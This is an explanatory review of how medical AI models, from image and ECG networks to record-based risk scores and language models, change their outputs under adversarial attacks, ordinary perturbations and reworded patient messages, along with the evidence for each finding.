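The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. One method, which searches for weights that still work well when changed slightly, reduced the share of quirks at 3 grey levels from about 40% to 16%, but disturbing the features took a change of the same size as before. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on deliberately altered inputs, made the change needed to disturb the features about four times as large.

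Quirks of a single network may also matter less in everyday use. Crawford and colleagues altered pictures to fool only one network, then made slight changes to them by flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring. The correct answer came back in about 86% of cases. When they made the same changes to pictures altered using the standard search, the wrong answer remained in 95% of cases.

Researchers have also recently studied how a network stores these features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart. Moving 1 unit along one of them then changes the reading for each of the other two by cos 120°, or −0.5. With thousands of overlapping features, slight changes to many of them can add up to a large change in another.

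Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one, though they note that researchers don't agree on the mechanism. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and making the models more robust reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition, so their results don't show how much of the network's fragility comes from superposition.

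The superposition account is compatible with the older ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In its account, adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those.

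Fragile features, together with model-specific quirks, are currently the explanation with the most direct support. Three groups have trained networks on the altered pictures and found that the networks learned something about ordinary ones. Nakkiran's counterexamples are consistent with this explanation. Superposition is a plausible account of what happens inside the network, but it has less evidence from realistic models so far. Most of these experiments used small photographs or artificial data, and the mix of causes could be quite different for chest X-rays or heart tracings.

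### What the training data leave open

Models that don't use images can be fragile too. Another cause of fragility is that many different functions can fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the model learns. Petersen and colleagues call this underspecification and list it among the severe challenges for medical machine learning.

Two blood measurements are enough to show it. Haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, is usually about three times the haemoglobin level in grams per decilitre. Suppose the ratio is exactly three for every patient in the training data, and the log-odds of some outcome fall by 0.3 for each extra gram of haemoglobin. Any pair of weights for which

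w(haemoglobin) + 3 × w(haematocrit) = −0.3

then gives the same prediction for every one of these patients. Now suppose a clerk enters a new patient's haematocrit as 39 instead of 36, in a case where the correct probability is 0.50.

| Weight on haemoglobin | Weight on haematocrit | Probability after the error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| 2.70 | −1.00 | 0.05 |

All three models would get identical results in any test on patients with the usual ratio. Developers can penalise large weights during training, which would steer it away from the last model and favour the one in the middle row. But then the training method, and sometimes chance, determines which model they get. For example, some kidney-injury models differ only in the random seed used to train them.

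Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose two patients' records differ only by one breath per minute in respiratory rate, but only one patient is labelled "deteriorated". A model that gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 must change its log-odds by 5.9 over that difference. Labelling rules with cut-offs help create such pairs, as when laboratory noise puts a patient on the wrong side of the creatinine cut-off for acute kidney injury.

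In an artificial test, Nakkiran trained a network to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, after giving 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Once the network matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer for almost every test image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. The data contained no fragile features, and the fragility came entirely from fitting the wrong labels.

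Training data constrain a model's output even less when an input is far from the examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. For 98% of them, the network assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit, and that probability averaged 93%. A linear score keeps rising as an input moves further in the same direction, so the inputs that least resemble the training data can produce the most confident answers. A different type of model, whose output falls off with distance from the examples it has learned, made no such errors on the noise but was much worse at recognising new digits. The probability a model assigns is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether an input is unusual.

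### Tree ensembles add up many learned cut-offs

Models such as eCARTv5 add up one number from each tree, so their output changes only in jumps. In that respect they are closer to NEWS2 than to a neural network. The score stays the same until a reading crosses a cut in the trees, and then every tree that uses that cut may move the patient to a different branch.

Whole-number readings make many of these jumps happen together. One tree might cut the breathing rate at 21.3 and another at 21.8, but a patient who goes from 21 to 22 breaths crosses both. Suppose 40 of a model's trees cut in this gap and each one changes the log-odds by 0.03 (invented figures). If all the changes are upward, they total 1.2, enough to move a probability of 0.10 to 0.27. If their directions are random, the typical total is only 0.19, which would raise the probability to 0.12 if it were upward.

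The changes will often go in the same direction, because training adds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If patients with 22 breaths a minute deteriorated more often in the training data, many trees will raise the score at that point. Part of such a jump may reflect a real difference in risk, and part may come from chance patterns in the records. The output for one patient is not enough to tell which part is larger.

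The size of the jump also depends on the patient's other readings, so one extra breath per minute can change the output a lot for one patient and not at all for another. As with NEWS2, a developer can calculate a limit on the jump, in this case by adding up the largest possible change in each tree that uses the reading. But the limit may be far above any change that occurs in practice, because there may be no patient for whom every tree changes by its largest amount at once.

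Tree models have an advantage on inputs far from their training data. Above the highest pulse cut-off, a further rise in pulse doesn't change the output, as in NEWS2. This prevents a single absurd reading from driving the score up without limit, but the score may still be wrong because the training data included few or no similar patients.

### Language models can diverge from one word

A language model has the same sources of sensitivity as other neural networks, plus another from the way it handles text, which is as tokens (words or pieces of words). A misspelled drug name may split into quite different tokens from the correct one, so an error that a reader barely notices can replace several of the model's inputs at once.

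The model then produces its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is a product in which each step depends on all the earlier ones:

P(answer) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose a patient asks whether to go to hospital, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 as the first token and "No" 0.49. A change of 0.08 in the log-odds swaps these probabilities. If the software always picks the likelier token, the answer now begins with "No", and the model chooses every later token based on that beginning. If a model writes out intermediate steps before its conclusion, a small change can alter the text at any of those steps. Two answers with different wording may still give the same advice.

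The answer can change even when the prompt does not. Most chat services choose each token by a random draw, weighted by the model's probabilities. If an answer contains ten points at which the choice is 0.9 to 0.1, two runs take the same path through all ten only about 14% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores z by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

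p(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 0.90 and 0.10 to about 0.99 and 0.01. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the token with the highest score.

Even then, two runs can differ because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With four significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Servers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text continues from a different token. The company running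 the service may also update the model between runs.

Some of this variation is avoidable. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can fix the version, the random seed and the order of calculation so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, though this usually makes the model slower. The model is still not robust, because a single typing error may change the answer, and the model will then give the changed answer every time. Where the variation remains, a test of how rewording affects the answer also has to measure how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

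## How much do models that read scans, heart tracings and patient records move under small changes?

When medical researchers test these models with adversarial changes, which are chosen to cause errors, accuracy often falls to zero, but most answers usually stay the same under ordinary changes, such as rotating a photograph. A hospital therefore can't use one kind of test to judge how a model will respond to the other kind of change.

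### Counting the decisions that change

The flip rate works for both kinds of test. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for testing medical models before hospitals use them, define it for a perturbation φ and a cut-off τ. Let d(x) be 1 if the model's score for patient x is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. Then, for n patients,

flip rate = (1/n) × Σ |d(xᵢ) − d(φ(xᵢ))|

Here is a made-up example with five patients and a cut-off of 0.50.

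| Patient | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.14 | no alert both times |
| B | 0.48 | 0.51 | changes to alert |
| C | 0.53 | 0.49 | changes to no alert |
| D | 0.71 | 0.66 | alert both times |
| E | 0.90 | 0.93 | alert both times |

Two of the five decisions change, so the flip rate is 40%. There are three alerts both times, so a hospital that only counted alerts would miss these changes. Patient D's score moves the most, but it is too far from the cut-off for the decision to change.

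Most experiments on images report accuracy rather than the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change. If accuracy falls by 27 percentage points, at least 27% of the answers must have changed. The flip rate may be higher, because some changes can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### Adversarial changes to three kinds of medical image

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of image-reading software that makes a diagnosis without a clinician. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) asked whether someone could manipulate such software. They built three models from public data, one to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up skin photographs. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard image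 network, trained first on everyday photographs and then on the medical images.

The first attack changed every pixel by at most 0.02 on the scale of the model's input, in 20 steps that each increased the model's error. People could not see the changes. The second attack added a visible patch that a program had designed to work on any image, at any position and angle. The researchers ran two versions of each attack. In the "white-box" version, the attacking program had full access to the target model. In the "black-box" version, it had access only to a separately trained model of the same design, and the researchers then tested the altered images on the target.

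| Accuracy on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. An accuracy of 0% means that the attack reversed every correct answer. Under the invisible white-box attack, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%.

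The last row is a control. Finlayson and colleagues took the image that the model most confidently assigned to the wrong class and pasted it on as a patch the same size as the designed one. It did much less harm than the designed patch, so covering part of the picture cannot explain the collapse. On chest X-rays, however, the AUROC still fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to random ranking, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. A model can have high accuracy and a near-random AUROC if most of the images are healthy and it calls nearly all of them healthy.

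This experiment showed that standard medical image networks have the same weakness as networks for everyday photographs. The black-box results matter most for security, because an outsider rarely has the hospital's model. Those results depended on the attacker knowing the network's design, although Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical models of the time were based on a few published designs.

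### Are scans easier to attack than photographs?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the experiment on the same three tasks, also with ResNet-50, and looked for the smallest change that worked. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, or one grey level, the simplest one-step attack reduced accuracy to 1.2% on retinal images, 1.9% on chest X-rays and 30% on skin images. Three stronger attacks, which take many small steps, reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% on all three.

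From this, Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which "often require" changes of more than 8/255. That figure does not support the conclusion, because it comes from another team's targeted attacks, in which the model has to give one particular wrong answer. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts. The two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two classes, since there is only one wrong answer, but with the thousand classes of a standard photograph collection, forcing one chosen answer is much harder than forcing any mistake.

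Their own results make the mismatch more serious, because untargeted attacks became easier when they added a third and a fourth diagnosis to the chest X-ray task. At a limit of 0.3/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four, though accuracy on unaltered images also fell as the number of classes increased. If the same pattern holds for photographs, untargeted attacks on a thousand classes should need smaller changes than 8/255. The AlexNet experiment by Szegedy and colleagues also suggests this, since it needed changes averaging less than two grey levels.

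Ma and colleagues have more direct evidence. They took individual medical images and photographs, moved each one step by step in two adversarial directions, and plotted the model's error. The error rose steeply around the medical images but stayed nearly flat around the photographs. They suggest two reasons. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, so large areas of the image can influence the answer. The second, which they consider more important, is that a network built to recognise a thousand kinds of object is far larger than a two-way medical decision needs, which leaves it free to learn a function with steep slopes. Researchers could test the second reason by training networks of several sizes on the same scans and comparing the changes needed to fool them.

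Medical images may well be more vulnerable, but comparing 1/255 with 8/255 does not show that they are. Which images are more vulnerable hardly matters to a hospital, because a change of one grey level is already invisible.

### Is a 2% adversarial change like scanner noise?

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) argue in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* that ordinary image noise may have an effect similar to that of adversarial attacks, which would make adversarial results much more worrying for everyday care. They trained DenseNet121, another widely used image network, on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and tested it on 150 more. Accuracy was 89.3% on the unaltered images. A one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 2.1% of its range, or about five grey levels, reduced accuracy to 62.0% (95% interval 54.2% to 69.8%),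 which is 41 fewer correct answers. Accuracy fell most on normal X-rays, from 78% to 42%.

Gabriel and Yusuf note that differences in scanner calibration, image compression and faulty transmission change pixels by similar amounts. They infer that medical models "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone" in routine use.

The inference fails because it considers the size of the changes but not their direction. The attack moved each pixel in the direction that worsened the model's prediction, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel. In the earlier linear example, which used images of the same size, a worst-case change of five grey levels would move the log-odds by 7.4, while typical random noise of the same magnitude would move them by 0.02. DenseNet121 is not linear, so these numbers do not carry over to it, but they show how much the effects of two equally large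 changes can differ.

Calibration and compression errors can be systematic, so they may change a model's output more than random noise of the same size. In the same example, with 60% of the weights positive, five grey levels of extra brightness would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.81. The conclusion could therefore be partly right even though the argument for it is wrong. Gabriel and Yusuf did not do the three further runs on the same 150 X-rays that would be needed to find out: one with random noise of 2.1%, one with a uniform 2.1% shift in brightness, and one with ordinary compression.

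Another of their results hints that ordinary changes, such as the blur caused when patients move or lenses go out of focus, may also be a problem. They blurred the attacked images slightly to try to remove the attack, and accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, about what guessing among three answers would give. But they reported no accuracy for blurred images without the attack, so the result doesn't show whether blur alone would make the model fail.

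The 62.0% figure also overstates accuracy against a determined attacker. When the researchers doubled the permitted change to 4.3%, accuracy rose slightly, to 64.0%. If the search had found the worst change each time, accuracy could not have risen, because every smaller change was still allowed. The one-step method evidently missed better attacks, and the many-step methods that reduced the ResNet-50 models' accuracy to almost nothing would probably find them. The figure doesn't measure the effect of scanner noise.

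DenseNet121 has about 7 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A hospital cannot predict from this result, or from the older ones on ResNet-50, how a large pretrained imaging model would behave.

### Ordinary changes to images

A mole has no right way up, so if a model changes its answer when a skin photograph is rotated, the change cannot reflect anything about the patient. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models* (Young and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that matched dermatologists at recognising melanoma. Simple transformations such as rotation led to false positives or false negatives for between 6.5% and 22% of skin lesions, depending on the set of images. The networks also gave inconsistent answers to photographs taken repeatedly in the same setting.

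These rates are far below the near-total failure under attack, but they are more relevant to a clinic because rotations happen without anyone searching for them. A doctor who photographs a mole twice will hold the camera slightly differently each time, and at these rates the second picture could lead to a different decision for a sizeable minority of patients.

A new camera changes the image in more complicated ways. In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, using the same data and procedure and changing only the random numbers at the start of the final stage of training. The ten performed almost identically on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that none of them had met in training. Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities on four familiar types of camera but differed clearly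 in reliability on the new one. A hospital relying on the usual test results could not have known how well the network it bought would work with the new camera.

This is weaker evidence about individual patients than a rotation test, because the new camera's images came from different patients. To isolate the camera's effect, someone would have to photograph the same eyes with both cameras.

### Heart tracings

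An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. Methods for attacking image models do not transfer directly to ECGs, because they alter each point separately and leave small square steps that no heart produces and a cardiologist would spot. Han and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, smoothed the changes to avoid these steps. The altered tracings looked genuine to human experts, but a network that detects irregular heart rhythms from single-lead ECGs, the kind that consumer devices can record, misclassified them.

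A heart tracing has fewer values than an image, so the gap between the effects of the worst change and a typical random one is smaller. A 30-second recording sampled 300 times a second has 9,000 values. In a linear score with equal-sized weights, the worst change would move the score about 95 times as far as a typical random change of the same size at each point, compared with 388 times for the image above. Smoothing further limits the changes an attacker can choose.

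Even so, the experiment is an adversarial test, so it does not show how often ordinary disturbances flip the model's output. In an ECG, the patient's breathing makes the whole line drift slowly up and down, muscle tremor adds fast jitter, and a loose electrode can distort a few beats. Slow drift is smooth, as the attack is, so it resembles the attack more closely than scanner noise resembles an attack on an X-ray. But the resemblance is little evidence that drift would push the score in a harmful direction. A better test would compare the model's outputs on two recordings of the same patient taken a minute apart, provided the rhythm had not changed in between.

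### Patient records: changing the input or moving the cut-off

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured two flip rates on models that use patient records and health surveys. For the first, they changed the inputs and kept the cut-off at 0.50. For the second, they kept the inputs fixed, tried 17 cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.90, and compared the decisions at each with those at 0.50. All the models in the table are gradient-boosted trees, the same type as eCARTv5.

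| Data and outcome | Cases tested | Average flip rate with changed inputs | Highest flip rate with moved cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with diabetes, readmission | 19,899 | 0.04% | 49.1% |
| 2024 interview survey, heart disease | 1,950 | 1.1% | 22.5% |
| 2023 interview survey, diabetes | 5,423 | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| 2021–2023 examination survey, diabetes | 820 | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| 2024 telephone survey, heart disease | 8,978 | 3.6% | 64.2% |
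| 1989 heart clinic data, heart disease | 61 | 7.8% | 34.4% |

On the hospital stays, changing the inputs flipped about eight of 19,899 decisions, while moving the cut-off flipped nearly half. Both results are correct because the tests changed different things. The first gave the model a different description of the same patient. The second kept every patient's score the same and changed the rule that turns the score into a decision.

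The second number depends only on how the scores are spread out. A decision changes when the score lies between the old cut-off and the new one, and in no other case:

flip rate from moving the cut-off = share of patients with a score between the two cut-offs

The 49.1% therefore means about half of the patients had scores between 0.50 and one end of the range, probably the lower end, since readmission is fairly uncommon. A hospital that lowers its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 does so to flag more patients, so the extra flags are intended. Lowering the NEWS2 trigger from 5 to 3 would also change many decisions, but that would not make the score unstable. The highest flip rate also comes from an extreme move. On an artificial set of patients that Bellibatlu and colleagues generated, moving the cut-off by 0.05 changed only about 2% of decisions, while the largest move changed 19.9%.

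The second test measures how clearly a model separates patients. The examination survey includes HbA1c results, so most of the diabetes scores are close to 0 or 1. The 2024 telephone survey had dropped its questions about high blood pressure and cholesterol. Without them, the heart disease model gave many people scores near the middle of the range, and the flip rate reached 64.2%.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On the artificial patients, three types of model had almost the same AUROC, between 0.955 and 0.963. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest flip rate when the inputs changed (1.9%, against 2.7% for logistic regression and 6.4% for the gradient-boosted trees) but the highest when the cut-off moved (30.6%).

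### How much does the 0.04% prove?

The low flip rate on the hospital stays does not show that the model's predictions would remain stable after a real change of coding system, because the experiment did not re-code any diagnoses. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed the test for changes in coding, such as a new edition of the diagnosis codes or a switch from one unit of measurement to another, but they only added random noise at two strengths and multiplied age by 1.05 or 1.06. They describe the noise as a baseline and advise hospitals to build tests from their own coding changes.

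Rescaling age is also an odd choice. It turns a 70-year-old patient into one of 73.5, and a good model should probably raise its risk estimate a little, so the test partly measures responsiveness. Averaging over the four changes also hides differences between them. On the artificial patients, the gentlest change in age flipped 2.5% of decisions and the stronger noise flipped 10.1%.

The position of the cut-off matters more than either of these points, because a flip rate is only informative at the cut-off that staff will use. If most patients score well below 0.50, their scores could move far without changing any decision. To catch a useful share of readmissions, a hospital would have to set a much lower cut-off. Many more patients would score close to it, and the same noise might flip far more than 0.04% of decisions.

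### Equal flip rates, different patients

Even at the right cut-off, an average can hide which patients are affected. Another team studied models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, including versions that differed only in the random seed used in training. When the team changed two features of hospital routine, the time of day at which events appear in the record and the set of laboratory tests ordered, the decisions that flipped were largely for different patients in each version.

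Suppose two versions of a model each flip 2% of their decisions among 10,000 patients (invented figures). Each flips 200 decisions, so they would look equally robust if compared only by flip rate. If both reacted to the same clinical ambiguity, the flips would mostly affect the same patients. If the flips were unrelated, only about four patients would be affected in both versions, and which patients received a different decision would depend on the random seed.

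A doctor who suspects kidney trouble orders more kidney tests, though, so the pattern of orders carries useful information about the patient. Shifting a patient's whole record by a few hours is a cleaner test of the model, because that change in the time of day should make little difference to the kidneys.

### Too little response to a sicker patient

A model can also fail by changing its output too little when a patient is seriously ill. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained models on 48 hours of intensive care data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, then tested them on artificial cases of patients who were clearly very ill. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases.

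The researchers made most of a set of 177,507 test cases from the real records of five patients who had survived with normal readings. They changed one or more vital signs to dangerous values and kept them there for the whole 48 hours. For 12 further cases, a program gradually worsened the readings of three other patients. The table gives the share of cases that three of the models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network that reads measurements in the order they were taken, and the "channel-wise" version processes each type of measurement separately before combining them.

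| Synthesised cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a dangerous level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several at dangerous levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three getting worse together | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A model can also raise its risk estimate when a patient improves. Pias and colleagues varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by adding points for eye, movement and speech responses, with higher totals for more alert patients. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with full marks for eyes and speech but no movement response. When the movement score improved from 1 to 3, the predicted risk rose to 0.58.

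Logistic regression had a simpler problem. A linear score with a single weight on temperature can only rise or only fall as temperature goes up, but both low and high temperatures are dangerous. NEWS2 avoids this by giving points at both ends. In the test where six vital signs were all dangerously high, the logistic regression model predicted a lower risk of death than for the healthy patient each case was derived from, so in this respect a readable model did worse than the opaque ones.

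Newer designs and adjusted training data helped only partly. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, responded more than the LSTM and recognised both high and low systolic blood pressure, but missed dangerously slow breathing and high temperature. Adding artificial examples of patients who died, or giving the real ones more weight in training, made little difference and sometimes made the response worse. Pias and colleagues blame the training data, in which extreme readings are rare and the individual vital signs of patients who died look much like survivors'.

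### How far to trust the 66%

The 66% was measured on artificial patients, so it is not the share of dying patients that such a model would miss on a ward. The researchers derived almost all the cases from five records. Many cases combine one extreme reading with otherwise perfect health for two days, which may never happen in a real patient. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published normal ranges, counting every patient with a persistently dangerous reading as a death. In the real data only 13.2% of patients died, and some patients with dangerous readings survive. A risk estimate of 15% for such a patient might be reasonable, but it would count as wrong here because the alert threshold was about 22%.

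The program that created the 12 worsening cases used the LSTM's error as a guide, changing whichever readings affected that model the most. This may explain why the LSTM recognised more of these cases than the other two models did.

The errors of direction are harder to excuse. The predicted risk should not fall when six vital signs become dangerous at once, or stay nearly flat as breathing slows to a dangerous rate, whatever the choice of label or threshold.

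### Why stability alone is the wrong goal

A model whose output barely changes with its input would score very well on a robustness test. When the channel-wise LSTM was given data for a patient who was breathing dangerously fast but was otherwise normal, it predicted an average 5% risk of death, far below the threshold. Changing the breathing rate by one or two breaths a minute would hardly change that prediction, so the flip rate would be close to zero.

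Training for stability could make this worse. Pias and colleagues warn that a model with a small Lipschitz constant may become even less sensitive to changes in the patient's condition. Suppose developers want to make sure that a miscount of one breath a minute never moves the predicted risk by more than 0.01:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 0.01 × |difference in breaths per minute|

The predicted risk for a patient who goes from 20 to 35 breaths a minute can then rise by at most 0.15. If it started at 0.05, it can reach only 0.20, which is below an alert threshold of 0.22. The limit that protects against a miscount also prevents an alert for this patient, unless other readings change as well. Developers could let the predicted risk rise faster around the rates where breathing becomes dangerous, but they would have to know those rates, and a miscount near them would matter again.

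So a developer needs two sets of tests. The first changes the inputs in ways that leave the patient's condition the same, and the decision should rarely change. The second changes them to reflect a sicker patient, and the score should rise. Neither set is useful alone, and both depend on clinicians to say which changes matter. The kidney tests and the rescaled age show that the answer is not always obvious.

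### What happens on the ward

Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 skin photographs a year and its model flips 10% of decisions when a picture is rotated. The number of changed decisions is

photographs × share that are rotated × flip rate when rotated

Rotation changes 20 decisions a year if 2% of the photographs are rotated, and 500 if half are. A laboratory test measures only how often rotating a photograph changes the decision. The share of photographs that are rotated depends on how staff hold the camera, and may differ between two clinics that use the same model.

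Even if an adversarial change works on every image in a laboratory, that does not show how often people would attempt it. Finlayson and colleagues describe hypothetical cases in which someone would have a motive. A dermatologist could alter photographs so that an insurer's model approves unnecessary surgery, and an insurer could alter images of mildly diseased eyes to avoid paying for treatment.

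A small test can also miss flipped decisions. If researchers apply a change to 150 images and no decision flips, the true flip rate could still be about 2%, or 200 decisions in 10,000. Decisions will flip more often on a ward with many borderline cases than in a test set of clearly sick and clearly healthy people.

A changed decision may also do no harm. The doctor may ignore the model, a second reading an hour later may correct the decision, or the new answer may be the right one. Working out the harm would require a record of what staff did after each alert and what happened to the patient.

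Hospitals can use measurements they already repeat to estimate how often ordinary variation changes a model's decision. When a nurse retakes a blood pressure after two minutes, or a radiographer repeats a slightly blurred X-ray, the hospital has two inputs for nearly the same clinical state. It can run the model on both and count how often the decision changes. This test includes the sources of error found in practice, in their real proportions, but the sample is not random because staff tend to repeat measurements that looked wrong the first time.

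## Does the wording of a patient's message change what a language model advises?

Patients with the same complaint describe it in different words. One cancer patient asks whether the rash on her arms and legs is a side effect of her treatment. Another asks the same question but starts with "Oh god" and adds an exclamation mark. Most doctors would probably give both the same advice. Researchers test whether language models do the same by rewriting patients' messages and comparing the models' answers.

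### Nine ways to rewrite a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used 61 questions to cancer doctors and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They had already left out cases in which the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian cancer. They then made nine versions of each message:

- the patient's gender swapped, or removed
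- uncertain language added ("maybe", "I think"), or colourful language ("wow", "really")
- exclamation marks in place of full stops
- typing errors at 3% of the characters
- extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions
- everything in lower case, or everything in capitals

A small language model, Llama-3-8B, made the changes to gender and tone, and a simple program made the other five. Four models then answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama-3-8B extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from their free-text answers: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or get a test, referral or other medical resource.

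A recommendation counted as changed if a yes became a no or the reverse. Because the models' output was partly random, at a temperature of 0.7, the researchers also ran the original messages several times and subtracted the rate at which recommendations changed between those runs. The table gives the remaining rate of changed recommendations, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Rewrite | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
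|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Advice on managing at home changed the most, by about 7 to 9% on average. Many of these changes meant less care. The share of patients advised to stay at home when doctors had said they needed more care was about 4 percentage points higher than in repeated runs of the original message. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed this.

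The rewrites also affected women and men differently. With extra white space, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. After most rewrites, the models were more likely to drop a recommendation to see a clinician when the patient was a woman. Advice on managing at home often changed more for men, but the models wrongly told women to stay at home more often than men.

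A third dataset, of 1,333 medical exam and dermatology cases, tested diagnosis instead of advice. Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points after rewriting, both on written cases and in simulated conversations. Changes as different as capital letters and a swapped gender lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so part of the fall may come from something the procedure did to every rewritten case.

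GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so all of these figures describe old models.

### How much would the advice change anyway?

Subtracting the change between identical runs is the right idea, but the result is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a model recommends a visit with probability p when it reads the original message and q when it reads the rewrite. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A run on the original and a run on the rewrite disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference between the two is

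excess change = (p − q)(2p − 1)

Here are three invented cases.

| Chance of "visit", original | Chance of "visit", rewrite | Two runs on the original disagree | Original and rewrite disagree | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 18% | 34% | +16 points |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 42% | 34% | −8 points |

The wording has its largest effect in the middle row, but the excess is zero because the model's answers to the original message were already evenly split. In the last row, the rewrite makes the answers more consistent, so the excess is negative. An average excess of 7% is therefore a net figure, and the wording may have influenced more than 7% of cases. Running each version of a message many times and comparing p with q directly would avoid this problem.

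Gourabathina and colleagues also tried to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but their text and table disagree about the result. In the text, they assume that unaltered messages would show no change between runs, and report that rewriting changed 24% of recommendations. The table, however, lists a 24% change for the unaltered messages too. If the table is right, colourful language added only 1.5 percentage points to the changes in advice on managing at home, and white space added 0.6. If the text is right, about a quarter of the advice depended on wording. Until someone resolves this, the main results at a temperature of 0.7 are safer to use.

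Wording can also carry information, which remains a problem even after a perfect correction for chance. A patient who writes that her pain is "really" bad may be in more pain, and one who "thinks" she has a fever may not have measured it. The same chest pain can also suggest different risks in a man and a woman. A change in the model's advice for reasons like these may be justified.

### Doctors read the same rewrites

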